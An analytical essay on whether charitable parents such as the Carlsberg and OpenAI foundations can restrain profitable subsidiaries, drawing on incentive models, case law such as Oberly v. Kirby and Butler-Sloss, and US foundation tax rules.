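# Can a nonprofit parent with a large equity stake restrain its commercial subsidiary?

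## How does a charity come to control a company, and what would restraining it mean?

A foundation-owned firm is a commercial business that a charity, foundation or trust controls. One of the earliest is the Danish brewer Carlsberg. In 1876 its owner, J.C. Jacobsen, gave a million kroner to set up the Carlsberg Foundation and asked the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters to choose five professors to run it. His will of 1882 left the foundation his brewery. The foundation took the brewery over on 1 October 1888, the year after his death, and remained sole owner until Carlsberg merged with its rival Tuborg in 1970 (Carlsberg Foundation, 2024). The Academy still elects the foundation's board, which holds the deciding votes in what is now one of the world's largest brewing groups. The board's five members are currently a scholar of organisations, a molecular biologist, a physicist, an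 Egyptologist and a nanoscientist, according to the foundation's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026).

These professors presumably care more about science than about selling beer, but much of the money they give to science comes from Carlsberg's dividends. The body that can stop the brewery from doing something lucrative therefore also gains when the brewery goes ahead. Can anyone count on such a parent (the charity, foundation or trust in control) to say no to its company when its mission calls for that? The question now matters for AI because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and held about 26% of it in October 2025. The foundation's stated mission is that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, and it might one day have to block the release of a powerful and profitable model.

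### Two boards, and two kinds of stake

The parent and the company have separate boards. The parent's board is responsible for carrying out the purpose that the founder wrote into the parent's charter. It elects the company's directors by voting the parent's shares at the company's general meeting. Those directors appoint the chief executive, approve large decisions and oversee the managers. Because the parent's board does not run the company, it has to act through these directors when it wants something stopped. It can talk to them and, if that fails, replace them. The Carlsberg Foundation describes its own practice as dialogue and participation, and accepts that managing Carlsberg is the job of Carlsberg's board and executives.

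When the parent owns every share, the same people can sit on both boards. With outside shareholders, the company has legal responsibilities to all its owners, as Thomsen (2012) points out in *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?*, and the parent has a controlling influence that it may choose not to use.

"Owning" a company can refer to an economic stake or to voting control. The parent's economic stake is its share of the profits and of the price if someone buys the company. Its voting control is its power to choose the company's directors. The two can differ when a company issues two classes of share with different voting rights.

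Suppose a company has 200 A shares with ten votes each and 800 B shares with one vote each. The parent keeps all the A shares and the public buys all the B shares. The parent then owns 200 of the 1,000 shares, or 20% of the equity, but has 2,000 of the 2,800 votes, or about 71%. It can choose the company's directors even though four-fifths of the profit goes to other shareholders. At ten votes to one, the parent would keep its majority as long as the A shares made up more than one-eleventh of the capital, or about 9%.

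If a charity instead held 700 of the B shares and no other shares, it would collect 70% of the profit but cast 25% of the votes. If one other owner held the A shares, the charity could not block any decision that requires a simple majority.

The split also determines who loses money when the parent blocks a profitable product on principle. If the parent with 20% blocks a product that would have earned 100 million, it gives up 20 million and the B shareholders give up 80 million. A small economic stake may make it easier to say no, since other shareholders bear most of the loss. But those shareholders will object, and the lost 20 million may still be a large part of what the parent has to spend.

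Carlsberg is close to the first example. At the end of 2025, the Carlsberg Foundation held 29.99% of the capital and 77.53% of the votes. According to Thomsen, European foundations commonly keep the shares with more votes and sell those with fewer to the public. This is why definitions of control refer to votes. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a template for legislators, presumes that a foundation has control if it holds a majority of the votes, and accepts that a smaller share may be enough if the other shareholders are scattered or have signed an agreement.

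### Why founders give companies away

Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) suggest in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that the founder of such a foundation is typically an entrepreneur near the end of life who wants his company to survive as a monument, often with his name on it. If he leaves it to his children, its survival will eventually depend on descendants he will never meet. A foundation has no owners to inherit or divide the shares, and the people who run it cannot keep the profits for themselves, so they have little financial reason to go against his wishes.

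Thomsen notes that a founder who only wanted to free the company from heirs could instead burn his share certificates. But the benefit would then go to the other shareholders, or to the managers and employees through higher pay. The founder needs somebody to hold the votes and use them as he would have, and he tries to instruct the holder in advance through the charter.

Tax is one reason founders have given their companies to foundations. Until 1987, a Danish founder could give shares to a foundation free of inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes. Thomsen (2026), in the research review *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, reports that far fewer owners choose this form of ownership now that Denmark taxes private wealth less. He adds that tax cannot be the only reason, because many of the large foundations are older than the taxes.

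These motives affect restraint because they shape the parent's mission. Some parents are devoted to a cause such as science or helping the poor and happen to own a company, but in many others the company comes first. Hansmann and Thomsen describe as typical the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint maker. Its charter defines the foundation's purpose as securing the company's continuation and development, and provides for gifts to good causes only "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled". Such a parent's mission seldom conflicts with the company's prosperity, so the parent could be faithful to its founder without ever restraining the company.

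Founders choose the first board. After that the board generally fills its own vacancies, though some charters reserve a seat for a descendant or let an outside body appoint a member or two. Hansmann and Thomsen treat Carlsberg, where an academy of scholars appoints the whole board, as an extreme case. The European Law Institute concedes that self-elected boards raise a problem of accountability, but it also warns that outsiders with the right to appoint may capture the foundation and use it for their own purposes. Shareholders can't remove a self-elected parent board, which leaves it free to restrain the company even when that costs the company money, but also free to do nothing while the mission fails.

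### How common the form is

Foundations that control companies are rare worldwide. Thomsen gives what he calls a very rough estimate of perhaps 2,500, with some 4,300 independent companies under them. *Foundation Ownership Around the World* (2023) puts foundation-owned firms at 0.6% of listed companies and 1.1% of the world's stock-market value.

Denmark is the major exception. It has more than 1,300 registered enterprise foundations (foundations that run or own businesses), although by Thomsen's estimate only 400 to 500 of them own companies, and about 100 large ones account for over 95% of the economic activity. Their companies make up more than half the value of the Danish stock market. Rasmussen (2026), in *Erhvervsdrivende fonde og deres betydning for Danmark*, counts 1,310 foundation-controlled companies in 2023. They were 0.3% of Denmark's private firms but provided 9% of private-sector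 jobs and 18% of private-sector value added. The twenty largest produced 88% of the group's value added, so generalisations from the Danish economy's experience with foundations rest largely on twenty firms.

Germany has far more of these foundations than Denmark, according to Thomsen, who gives no count; one of them owns the engineering company Robert Bosch. They matter less in the German economy, since no other country seems to have as many large foundation-owned companies as Denmark. The same literature gives only one Indian example, the Tata group, which is the country's largest business group and is controlled by charitable trusts. The form was also common in the United States until a 1969 tax law stopped private foundations from holding more than a fifth of a company's voting shares. Hansmann and Thomsen name the Hershey chocolate company, in which a school's trust holds a majority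 of the votes, as a prominent survivor. They also cite the many American hospital groups that have a nonprofit at the top. The European Law Institute mentions two more companies, the clothing company Patagonia and the food company Newman's Own, which qualify for narrow exceptions in the tax rules.

Most of these figures come from people who work closely with the foundations. Thomsen wrote his review, and Rasmussen her article, for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary. The Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations have also helped pay for Thomsen's research and for the model law. These ties are hardly a reason to distrust a count of companies, but the same researchers also argue that foundations make good owners, and that argument calls for more care.

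### What counts as restraint

Restraint means blocking, delaying or changing something profitable because it conflicts with the parent's mission. Jacobsen's will required his breweries to perfect the art of making beer "regardless of immediate profit". The five professors would be restraining Carlsberg if they made it drop a profitable but poorly made beer because of that requirement.

A charity does not restrain its company by giving away the profits. The Carlsberg Foundation awarded a record 1,026 million kroner in 2025, most of it for basic research and some for a museum of national history and for projects with young people. Carlsberg had already made the profits, and the grants did not require it to sell less beer. If anything, the grants give the foundation a reason not to restrain Carlsberg, because future grants depend on its dividends. A parent's record of giving is therefore no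 evidence that it would restrain its company.

Stepping in to raise profits does not count as restraint either, and this mistake is harder to avoid because researchers often praise parents for doing so. Hansmann and Thomsen scored the parents of 110 Danish companies on features that lead a foundation's directors to concentrate on the company's performance, above all its profitability, and found that companies whose parents scored higher did better. The parents' attention therefore seems to make a difference, but this does not show that they would use it to restrain the pursuit of profit, and a board that has learned to think like an owner might be slower to do so.

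A parent that accepts lower earnings this year to earn more in ten years is a borderline case, since any sensible long-term investor might do the same. The choice counts as restraint only if the parent would still make it expecting to earn less overall. Jacobsen's phrase is ambiguous on this point, because he wrote of *immediate* profit, and fine beer may well be profitable in the long run.

Refusing to sell the company is harder to classify. Hansmann and Thomsen write that Danish foundations "can and do refuse" offers for their companies, and where the charter makes the company's independence part of the mission, turning down a high bid meets the definition of restraint. But the directors who turn it down also keep their own positions, and the company carries on as before. A refused takeover is therefore weak evidence that the parent would stop a harmful product.

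Restraint can also work without leaving any record, because managers who expect a veto may never propose the plan. A parent with no known vetoes might therefore be powerless, or the subsidiary's managers might already avoid what it would block. The only way to tell is to examine what powers the parent has and what reasons it would have to use them.

### Four tests

Restraint is credible when outsiders have good reason to expect the parent to restrain its subsidiary even if the parent would lose a great deal by doing so. Four tests help judge whether restraint is credible, and they can be tried on Carlsberg.

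The parent needs the power to restrain the company, which it lacks if it doesn't have enough votes to replace the company's directors or has signed away the relevant decision. The Carlsberg Foundation has this power, with 77.53% of the votes.

The parent also needs a motive to restrain the company, and it can lose that motive if it depends so heavily on the company's money that its board comes to treat the company's profit as the mission. The Carlsberg Foundation valued its holding in Carlsberg at about 37 billion kroner at the end of 2025, against net assets of 47 billion. A 10% fall in Carlsberg's share price would reduce the value of that holding by more than three years of grants at the current rate. The professors on the foundation's board are not paid in Carlsberg shares, but they would have to turn down applicants if the foundation had less to give.

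A parent may fail to restrain its company because the parent's board learns of a danger too late, or hears about it only from managers who want to go ahead. Two of the five professors on the Carlsberg Foundation's board also sit on the brewery's board, one of them as deputy chair. This overlap keeps the parent informed, but it also brings the parent's directors closer to the people they may have to overrule. For that reason, the European Law Institute suggests limiting overlap, and Denmark's code for foundations recommends that most members of a parent's board not sit on the company's board.

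The last test is enforcement, which requires someone able to hold the parent's board to its duty. A parent fails this test when no outsider has both the right and the will to act against a board that does nothing. A board that wants to protect the mission can manage without an enforcer, so the test matters most where that motive is weak. In Denmark, the public authority checks that a foundation obeys the law and its charter, but it cannot intervene in business decisions. Hansmann and Thomsen note that private parties generally have no standing to sue the directors for mismanagement.

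## Why would a charity that lives on a company's profits hold the company back?

Hansmann and Thomsen report in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) that directors of Danish foundations receive a fixed annual fee and no shares, options or bonuses. When the company earns more, the foundation gets richer, but its directors' pay stays the same. People who gain nothing personally from a harmful product should find it easier to stop it. This is probably the best reason to expect restraint from a charity, and it comes from a theory about why nonprofits exist.

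### Directors who cannot pocket the gain

A nonprofit may earn a profit, but it may not pay it out to the people who control it. Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this rule reassures customers who cannot judge what they are buying. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) gives the example of a patient who needs a hospital in an emergency and has little chance to shop around. The owners of a for-profit hospital could skimp on care and keep the savings. Managers of a nonprofit hospital have less reason to skimp because they could not keep the money.

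Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modelled this argument in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. An entrepreneur sells something at an agreed price, collects the money and only then decides how good to make it. The buyer cannot sue over poor quality, because no court could verify it. Cutting quality saves the entrepreneur money but also hurts him in other ways, such as by damaging his reputation or troubling his conscience. In an ordinary firm he keeps the savings as income, but in a nonprofit he can spend them only on perks such as a nicer office or longer holidays. A dollar of perks is worth only *d* dollars of income to him, where *d* is less than one.

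Let *c(q)* be the cost of producing quality *q*, and *b* the entrepreneur's non-cash loss from each unit of quality he withholds. In an ordinary firm, he raises quality until the cost of another unit equals the loss it prevents, so c′(q) = b. In a nonprofit, he could otherwise spend that money only on perquisites, which he values at a fraction *d* of their cost. He therefore raises quality until d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. Because b/d is larger than b, and each further unit of quality costs more than the one before, the nonprofit produces higher quality.

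Suppose a shortcut would save an organization $100 but cause the entrepreneur running it $80 worth of guilt and lost reputation. The owner of an ordinary firm keeps the $100, so he takes the shortcut and is $20 better off. The head of a nonprofit with the same conscience would receive the savings as perquisites, which she values at only $60, so she doesn't take it because she would be $20 worse off.

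The result depends on the shortcut hurting the buyer (or an employee or donor), making money, and having some non-financial downside for the person who decides whether to take it. It also depends on the entrepreneur being unable to turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company and keep the profits once the customers have paid.

The model seems to apply even more strongly to a parent's directors. Directors on a fixed fee receive no cash or perquisites when the company takes a shortcut, so *d* is close to zero and a mild dislike of the harm should be enough to make them stop it. But the rule against taking profits binds only the directors. The company's executives, who propose the products, may own shares and options.

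Hansmann and Thomsen also doubt that Danish foundations have much to do with protecting customers, who can judge beer, container shipping and hearing aids well enough. In their view, the rule against taking profits protects the founder's wishes after his death, so it leads a foundation to restrain its company only if the founder wanted that.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the manager of a nonprofit will cheat too, because managers want leisure as well as income, and poor quality takes less effort as well as less money. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, this amounts to setting *b* at zero, so both kinds of firm do the minimum whatever the value of *d*. This seems too strong as a claim about everyone who runs a charity, since some of them surely have a conscience. But removing the reward for doing harm does not give anyone a reason to prevent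 it. To veto a product, a director has to learn about it, quarrel with executives and perhaps replace them, and a director on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for doing so.

Hwang and Lund think a purpose can supply the missing reason. They argue that it can align managers and employees even without shareholders to monitor them. But they offer this to explain why nonprofit businesses succeed, and a purpose that makes people work harder for a company won't necessarily make them willing to stop it.

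### More profit, more good

If the parent pursues its mission by spending money, caring about that mission gives directors a reason to want profits. An extra billion could pay for vaccines, research or scholarships, and anyone who proposes to forgo it has to explain why the recipients should go without. Directors can sincerely make this argument for any profitable product.

The argument undermines the central assumption of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, that a nonprofit entrepreneur discounts the firm's profit because he can only spend it on offices and holidays. A director who believes in the parent's grants may not discount the profit at all. He may even value a dollar for malaria research more than a dollar for himself, in which case *d* is above one and he has a stronger incentive than an ordinary owner to take the shortcut.

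Some experimental evidence suggests that people work harder for money when a charity will get it. In *Charity, incentives, and performance*, Holmén and Dijk ran a laboratory experiment with participants acting as employers and workers. Both groups earned more when the employers were working on behalf of a charity, and the workers responded to the employers' suggested effort levels only in that case. Nobody lost by this, so the experiment is not evidence that people would harm others to earn money for a charity.

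However, higher profits do not always lead to more good. Capps, Carlton and David tested whether nonprofit hospitals with more market power provide more charity care in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, and found no evidence that they do. A director who defends a harmful product because its profits fund grants still has to show that the extra money would be put to good use.

### The choice as an inequality

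The arguments on both sides fit into one inequality. It is only an illustration, since no board is likely to calculate this way. A parent that cares about its mission restrains its company when

H > v × s × C

where H is the mission value of the harm avoided, C is the company's loss of value, s is the parent's economic stake and v is the mission value the parent puts on each dollar of its own. The parent loses s × C dollars, and multiplying by v converts them into the good it could have done with them.

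Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, derive a similar condition for a shareholder who votes on whether a company should stop polluting. If the clean-up costs C and prevents harm H, a shareholder with a fraction s of the company loses s × C, and the other shareholders lose (1 − s) × C. Let λ, between zero and one, be the weight he gives to other people's welfare. He votes for the clean-up when

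λ × [H − (1 − s) × C] > s × C

The parent's inequality leaves out the other shareholders' losses, on the assumption that their wealth is not part of the parent's mission. Without that term, dividing by λ gives H > (1/λ) × s × C, so v corresponds to 1/λ.

Broccardo and colleagues apply their condition to the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 DuPont could have incinerated PFOA, a toxic substance, for $19 million, but it chose to release it into the Ohio River, at an estimated social cost of $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company. Incineration would have cost the family $3.8 million and brought everyone else a net gain of about $335 million. The family would therefore have preferred to pollute if it gave other people's welfare a weight below roughly 0.01. This calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision. Incineration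 would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market 19 cents. Large shareholders, as parents often are, may therefore do damage when a company harms outsiders, because they put too much weight on profit.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its parent holds 25%, close to the OpenAI Foundation's share in October 2025. The other numbers are round figures chosen for illustration. A restraint that lowers the company's value by 4%, or $4 billion, costs the parent $1 billion, which is two years of grants at $500 million a year. If a dollar of grants does as much good as a dollar of harm does damage (v = 1), the parent restrains the company when the harm exceeds $1 billion.

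| Who decides | Economic stake | Own loss | Harm needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, v = 1 | 25% | $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Parent with excellent uses for money, v = 3 | 25% | $1 billion | More than $3 billion |
| Parent with more than it can spend well, v = 0.1 | 25% | $1 billion | More than $100 million |
| Parent with no stake | 0% | Nothing | Any harm at all |
| Investor who gives the harm no weight | 25% | $1 billion | No amount is enough |

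The larger a parent's stake, the greater the harm must be before the parent will restrain its company. Yet a parent with a large stake may still restrain its company more than an ordinary investor would, because it gives some weight to the harm. An investor who is indifferent to the harm would have no reason to favour restraint even if he owned only a thousandth of one per cent of the company, because he would still lose $40,000 and see no benefit to offset the loss.

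The lowest threshold may not be the best one. In the model of Broccardo and colleagues, a benevolent planner would order the clean-up only if the harm exceeded the total cost, here $4 billion. The parent with a 25% stake and a v of one would block a product that does $2 billion of harm, and other shareholders would bear $3 billion of the cost. Its threshold matches the planner's only when v × s equals one, which at this stake means each dollar of grants does four dollars' worth of good.

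The third row of the table gives some grounds for optimism about rich parents. Glaeser and Shleifer reach a similar result for donations. If each extra dollar of perquisites is worth less than the last, a richer nonprofit gains less from extra revenue, and its quality rises. But a parent that grows rich through its company also has more to lose. A 4% loss is ten times as large when the company is worth ten times as much, so v would have to fall to a tenth of its former value to keep the bar unchanged.

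If v falls in exact proportion to the parent's wealth, and all that wealth is in the company, the size of the stake doesn't affect the result. A parent with 10% of the company and a parent with 90% each lose 4% of their wealth. For such parents, financial dependence matters more than the size of the stake.

The harm, H, is also often a guess, whereas investors can at least estimate what a veto would do to the company's value. Suppose a product has some chance of causing $50 billion of damage. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is $500 million, and the parent with a v of one lets the product go ahead. If it is 3%, the expected harm is $1.5 billion, and the parent stops it. Outsiders may be unable to prove which estimate is right, and a director who is worried about the grants can choose the lower one without feeling dishonest.

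*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on roughly this kind of temptation. In each of 20 rounds, participants saw a number from a partner (in fact a computer), rolled a die in private and reported the result. They could win money only if the two numbers matched. For half of them, winning also brought a small donation to a charity of their choice. Honest players would report 3⅓ matches on average. Without the donation, the median was three, not significantly more than chance. With it, the median was four when the partner's numbers looked honest and five when they looked suspiciously high, both significantly more than chance.

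The donation increased cheating overall, though in direct comparisons the difference was significant only with the suspicious partner. Unlike a parent's directors, the players also stood to win money for themselves, and earlier experiments on cheating for other people's benefit gave mixed results. The evidence is therefore suggestive at most, but it fits the worry that good causes make it easier to distort a number that nobody can check.

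### Pressures that remain without a stake

If s is zero, the parent loses nothing itself when it holds the company back, but everyone else with a stake in the profits still does. A company that needs outside capital has to persuade investors that the parent will let it earn a return. If they expect vetoes, they will pay less for their shares or ask the parent to give up some of its powers before they invest. A parent that receives none of the profit may still give way, because the company might not survive without their money.

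Keeping investors at a distance can also leave a company short of capital. Børsting, Kühn and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies* that this can happen when a foundation is short of funds but reluctant to give up control. They suggest that in a crisis, the shortage of capital could make the company more short-sighted than an investor-owned one.

Staff who hold shares also lose money when the parent restrains the company. If employees own 10% of the company in the example, the restraint costs them $400 million between them. They can protest or leave for a competitor, and the parent cannot run the company without them. Hansmann and Thomsen expect employee shareholders to push for better performance, partly through worker representatives on the boards of both the foundation and the company. They regard this as a benefit, and it may well be one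 for an ordinary brewery, but the pressure is towards profit. Some employees will have joined because of the mission and may want more restraint, but the more of their savings they hold in the company's shares, the more money it would cost them.

Competitors affect H, the other side of the inequality, because restraint avoids only the harm that would not have happened otherwise. If a product would do $5 billion of harm, but a competitor would launch something similar and cause 90% of that harm anyway, the parent's veto avoids $500 million. This is below the $1 billion bar, and the competitor collects the profits. A parent with no stake should still use its veto, because its bar is zero. But if the competitor would be more careless, a veto could increase the total harm. H would then be negative, and the parent would have no reason to restrain its company, whatever its stake. This reasoning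 is sometimes correct, but every competitor can use it, so each may go ahead because the others would.

### Promises made before anyone knows the price

A founder who foresees these pressures might have the parent promise restraint early, when keeping the promise would cost it very little. Suppose the parent owns 25% of a company worth $1 billion and promises to block any product that would do more than $500 million of harm. A veto that cut the company's value by 4% would cost the parent $10 million. Once the company is worth $100 billion, a veto that cut its value by the same 4% would cost the parent $1 billion, and if v is still one, the parent would rather allow a product that does $600 million of harm.

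By that time the promise has already attracted donors and early staff and won public trust, and the parent does not have to give up what it gained. Breaking the promise may lose it future trust, which matters, but that loss may be small compared with $1 billion. The entrepreneur in Glaeser and Shleifer's model is in the same position once his customers have paid, so nonprofit status reassures them only if he cannot convert the firm and keep the money. The nonprofit form also becomes less attractive in their model as profits rise, so the temptation to abandon it should be greatest in a very successful company.

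Hwang and Lund describe Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, as a benefit corporation whose founders gave control to a charitable trust. Its original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to binding the company in advance.

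The change does not prove bad faith. If a pause by one company would only give the lead to less careful ones, H was smaller than it had seemed in 2023, and keeping the promise might have done little good. But a company that had found its promise too great a sacrifice could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was true. Anthropic could also make the change itself, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. A promise of restraint is hardly credible if the body that made it can rewrite it after learning how much it would have to give up.

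## What does the law require of the parent's board, and who can enforce it?

A parent's promise to restrain its subsidiary would be more reliable if someone outside the parent could enforce it. The directors of a charity owe a legal duty to its purpose, and a public official can sue them if they neglect it. But that duty is much easier to enforce against directors who take the charity's money for themselves than against directors who let a profitable subsidiary carry on as usual.

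### Duties to the purpose and to the money

The directors of a charitable corporation and the trustees of a charitable trust owe the charity loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting for the charity's purpose rather than for themselves, the founder's family or the company. Care means finding out what they need to know and thinking before they decide. They must also invest prudently, which normally means seeking a good return at a sensible level of risk and spreading the money across different investments.

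For most charities, the duty to protect the charity's property agrees with the duty to serve its purpose, because well-invested money pays for more of the mission. For a parent with a commercial subsidiary, the two may conflict. Directors who block a harmful but profitable product give up some of the charity's property, but allowing the product may fail the purpose that property is meant to serve. They could defend either choice as their duty, unless a court is willing to rank one duty above the other.

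### The Kirby family's share swap

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court set out the standards for the state's charitable corporations. The OpenAI Foundation is incorporated in Delaware. The case concerned the F.M. Kirby Foundation, established in 1931. The founder's son left it about a million shares in Alleghany, a holding company. By 1985 the foundation owned 15% of Alleghany, and those shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets.

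The foundation's directors were four of the founder's grandchildren. One, Fred Kirby, was president of the foundation's board and chairman of Alleghany. His brother sat on both boards, and all four personally owned large blocks of Alleghany shares.

Federal tax law gave the foundation until 1986 to cut its holding in Alleghany to 2%. Alleghany offered to take the shares in exchange for some of its American Express shares. Alleghany's bankers wanted a discount, because the foundation had to sell and would struggle to find another buyer at the market price. The foundation's lawyer wanted a premium, because the swap would save Alleghany about $26 million in tax. They settled on market prices, and the foundation exchanged 1,118,826 Alleghany shares for 2,062,940 American Express shares. The foundation's board did not look for other buyers or ask an investment bank whether the price was fair.

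A family quarrel brought all this to court. The foundation's charter required at least three members, who elect the directors, but Fred had been the only member for eleven years. In 1984 he secretly appointed his wife and four children as members. When his siblings found out, they tried to replace the new members by changing the bylaws, and Fred and his family removed the siblings from the board. The siblings sued in August 1986. Delaware's attorney general joined them in attacking Fred's control, but also challenged the share swap, which the siblings had voted for.

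He wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost never lets trustees do business with themselves. The court applied corporate law instead, because the founder had chosen to set up a corporation. In corporate law, a deal in which directors have a personal interest can stand if independent directors approve it or a court finds it fair. The Kirby foundation had no independent directors, so the four had to meet a test called entire fairness, which covers both how they made the deal and the price they got.

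The court ruled against the attorney general and the siblings, finding that the foundation's directors had met their legal duty. The two sides had bargained hard for over a month, and any other buyer would probably have paid less. The foundation had no right to a share of Alleghany's tax saving, which would have been lost if Alleghany had abandoned the deal.

The court's remarks on directors' everyday decisions matter more than the swap to whether a parent can restrain its subsidiary. The court held that people who control a charitable corporation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that they exceed their powers if they do anything that clearly threatens either. But it did not explain what they should do when advancing the goals would reduce the charity's assets. It also held that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's valid decisions,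 just as they cannot second-guess those of a business.

The attorney general also objected that Fred had used the foundation's votes to elect himself to Alleghany's board. The court saw nothing wrong with this unless it harmed the foundation. It found that Fred had managed the foundation capably, noting that its assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million and its yearly grants from $200,000 to $8 million. Such growth is a reasonable measure for a foundation that exists to give money away, but a parent that never restrained its company would do very well by it.

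### When trustees may accept lower returns

English judges have been clearer about which duty comes first. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2022), the High Court heard from the trustees of two charities that work mainly on protecting the environment and relieving poverty, and that hold about £64 million between them. The trustees wanted to drop investments that did not fit the goals of the Paris climate agreement. This would rule out more than half of all publicly traded companies, and one trustee accepted that it might reduce returns in the short term.

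The environmental trustees were unsure of the law because of a 1992 case brought by the Bishop of Oxford. The judge in that case had remarked that a cancer charity, for example, should not buy tobacco shares if its trustees thought them contrary to its purpose, even if avoiding them meant a significant financial loss. The environmental trustees thought this might mean that the law banned all investments that conflicted with a charity's purpose.

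Mr Justice Green held that there was no ban. Trustees' overriding duty is to further the charity's purposes, and they normally do so by investing for the best return at an appropriate level of risk. If they reasonably believe that an investment may conflict with those purposes, they can exclude it after weighing the likelihood and seriousness of the conflict against those of the financial loss. This is much the same comparison as H > v × s × C, with a probability on each side. Trustees who weigh these properly and reach a reasonable result have done their duty, even if the court would have decided differently.

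The regulator and the attorney general argued that these trustees had not shown that they had weighed the financial cost. The trustees' investment managers thought the new portfolio could still earn 4% a year above inflation. The judge was satisfied that the trustees had weighed the cost, and he approved the policy.

Lawyers differ on how much the Butler-Sloss judgment changed. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a Cambridge case note, describes trustees' discretion as broader than people had understood. The Charity Commission took the view in its *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case* (2022) that the judgment clarified existing principles without fundamentally altering them. The Commission, which has since replaced this guidance, also stressed that trustees need not exclude any investment on non-financial grounds and can, where appropriate, invest purely for the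 best return.

The judgment concerns the choice of investments, so it would have to be extended to cover a parent that votes its shares against a product. The two charities could still choose from nearly half the market, whereas a parent that blocks its only company's best product has no comparable alternative, and a court might examine the loss more closely. Even so, the case should reassure directors who want to restrain a company. English trustees facing a momentous decision can ask a court to bless it beforehand, which protects them if someone challenges it later. But nobody can use this procedure to make trustees restrain a company if they would rather have the money.

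### Who can sue

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too many and too vaguely defined to act for themselves. In Delaware, the attorney general therefore represents them. The state's Supreme Court has said that an attorney general who does not challenge a conflicted deal effectively approves it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

Potential recipients of a parent's grants, and members of the public who fear its company's product, usually cannot sue over the board's conduct. Someone injured by the product can sue the company, but only after the harm that restraint was supposed to prevent. Donors can rarely sue either, unless they reserved that right when they made the gift or founded a charitable trust in a state that lets founders sue. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, has sued to hold it to its original purpose.

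Directors are better placed to enforce the board's duties. The court let the Kirby siblings challenge Fred's conduct even though he had removed them from the board. A dissenting director also knows things that an attorney general would have to discover. Without the siblings' quarrel with Fred, the state might never have looked at the share swap. But a board that chooses its own members can avoid appointing people likely to dissent.

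In England the Charity Commission and the attorney general share supervision of charities, and others generally need permission to bring a case about how a charity is run. Even the trustees in Butler-Sloss needed permission, which the judge granted because he considered that the Commission had refused it.

In the Kirby case, Delaware's attorney general complained that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official" for protection. The court replied that state law gave him that job, and that even a complete ban on conflicted deals would need an official to enforce it.

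### How often regulators act

The American state offices that oversee charities usually have small budgets. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed these offices in 2013 and 2014 and found about 355 staff, including accountants and support staff, across 48 states and territories. In 31% of these jurisdictions, the office had less than one full-time post. *The Lesser Foundation Excise Taxes* (Schmalbeck, 2019) puts the number of public charities and private foundations in 2015 at about 300,000, or more than 800 for each member of staff. State regulators also describe limited resources for enforcement in many states (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025, *Charitable Oversight*).

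Fundraising abuse was the most common area of enforcement for these offices, named by 62% of them, compared with 36% for governance. Almost all (98%) wrote letters to charities about problems, and 79% used injunctions or other formal litigation. These percentages show how many offices use each tool, but not how often they use it or whether it works. Lott and colleagues did not try to measure the amount of enforcement, and the Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* (2018) does not measure it either. Another Urban Institute analysis of the survey found that staffing was related to the scope of an office's work, but this does not show that the work was effective.

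Averages may understate what a state would do about a large and famous parent. Attorneys general found the lawyers to intervene when the Hershey trust planned to sell its company and when OpenAI restructured. In both cases, though, the parent had proposed a transaction that officials could review in advance. States that require charities to give notice of their plans most often require it for mergers, dissolutions and sales of assets, so a parent that lets its company launch a product has nothing to report.

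### The American limit on owning companies

Congress treated private foundations differently and made it almost impossible for them to control a company. A private foundation typically gets its money from one donor or family and gives grants. Under *Internal Revenue Code § 4943*, enacted in 1969, it may hold at most 20% of a company's voting shares, minus whatever its managers, its major donors and their families hold. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company. Any foundation may keep 2%, and the Kirbys owned so much of Alleghany that their foundation could keep no more.

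Suppose a foundation holds half the shares of a company worth $1 billion, and the foundation's insiders hold none. The excess is 30%, or $300 million. The foundation owes 10% of that, or $30 million, for each year it keeps the excess. If it still hasn't sold the excess by the time the tax authority formally demands the money, it owes another 200%, or $600 million. A foundation that receives the shares as a gift has five years to sell before any of this applies, and can get five more if the gift is unusually large and complicated. Schmalbeck regards the rule as effectively a prohibition, because no sensible foundation would pay the tax instead of selling.

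The reasons came mainly from a 1965 Treasury report. The Treasury feared that companies with tax-exempt owners would compete unfairly, and that families would use foundations to keep control of their businesses and do themselves favours. It also feared that such companies might pay low dividends and keep charities waiting for their money, and that a foundation's managers might become more interested in the business than in the charity.

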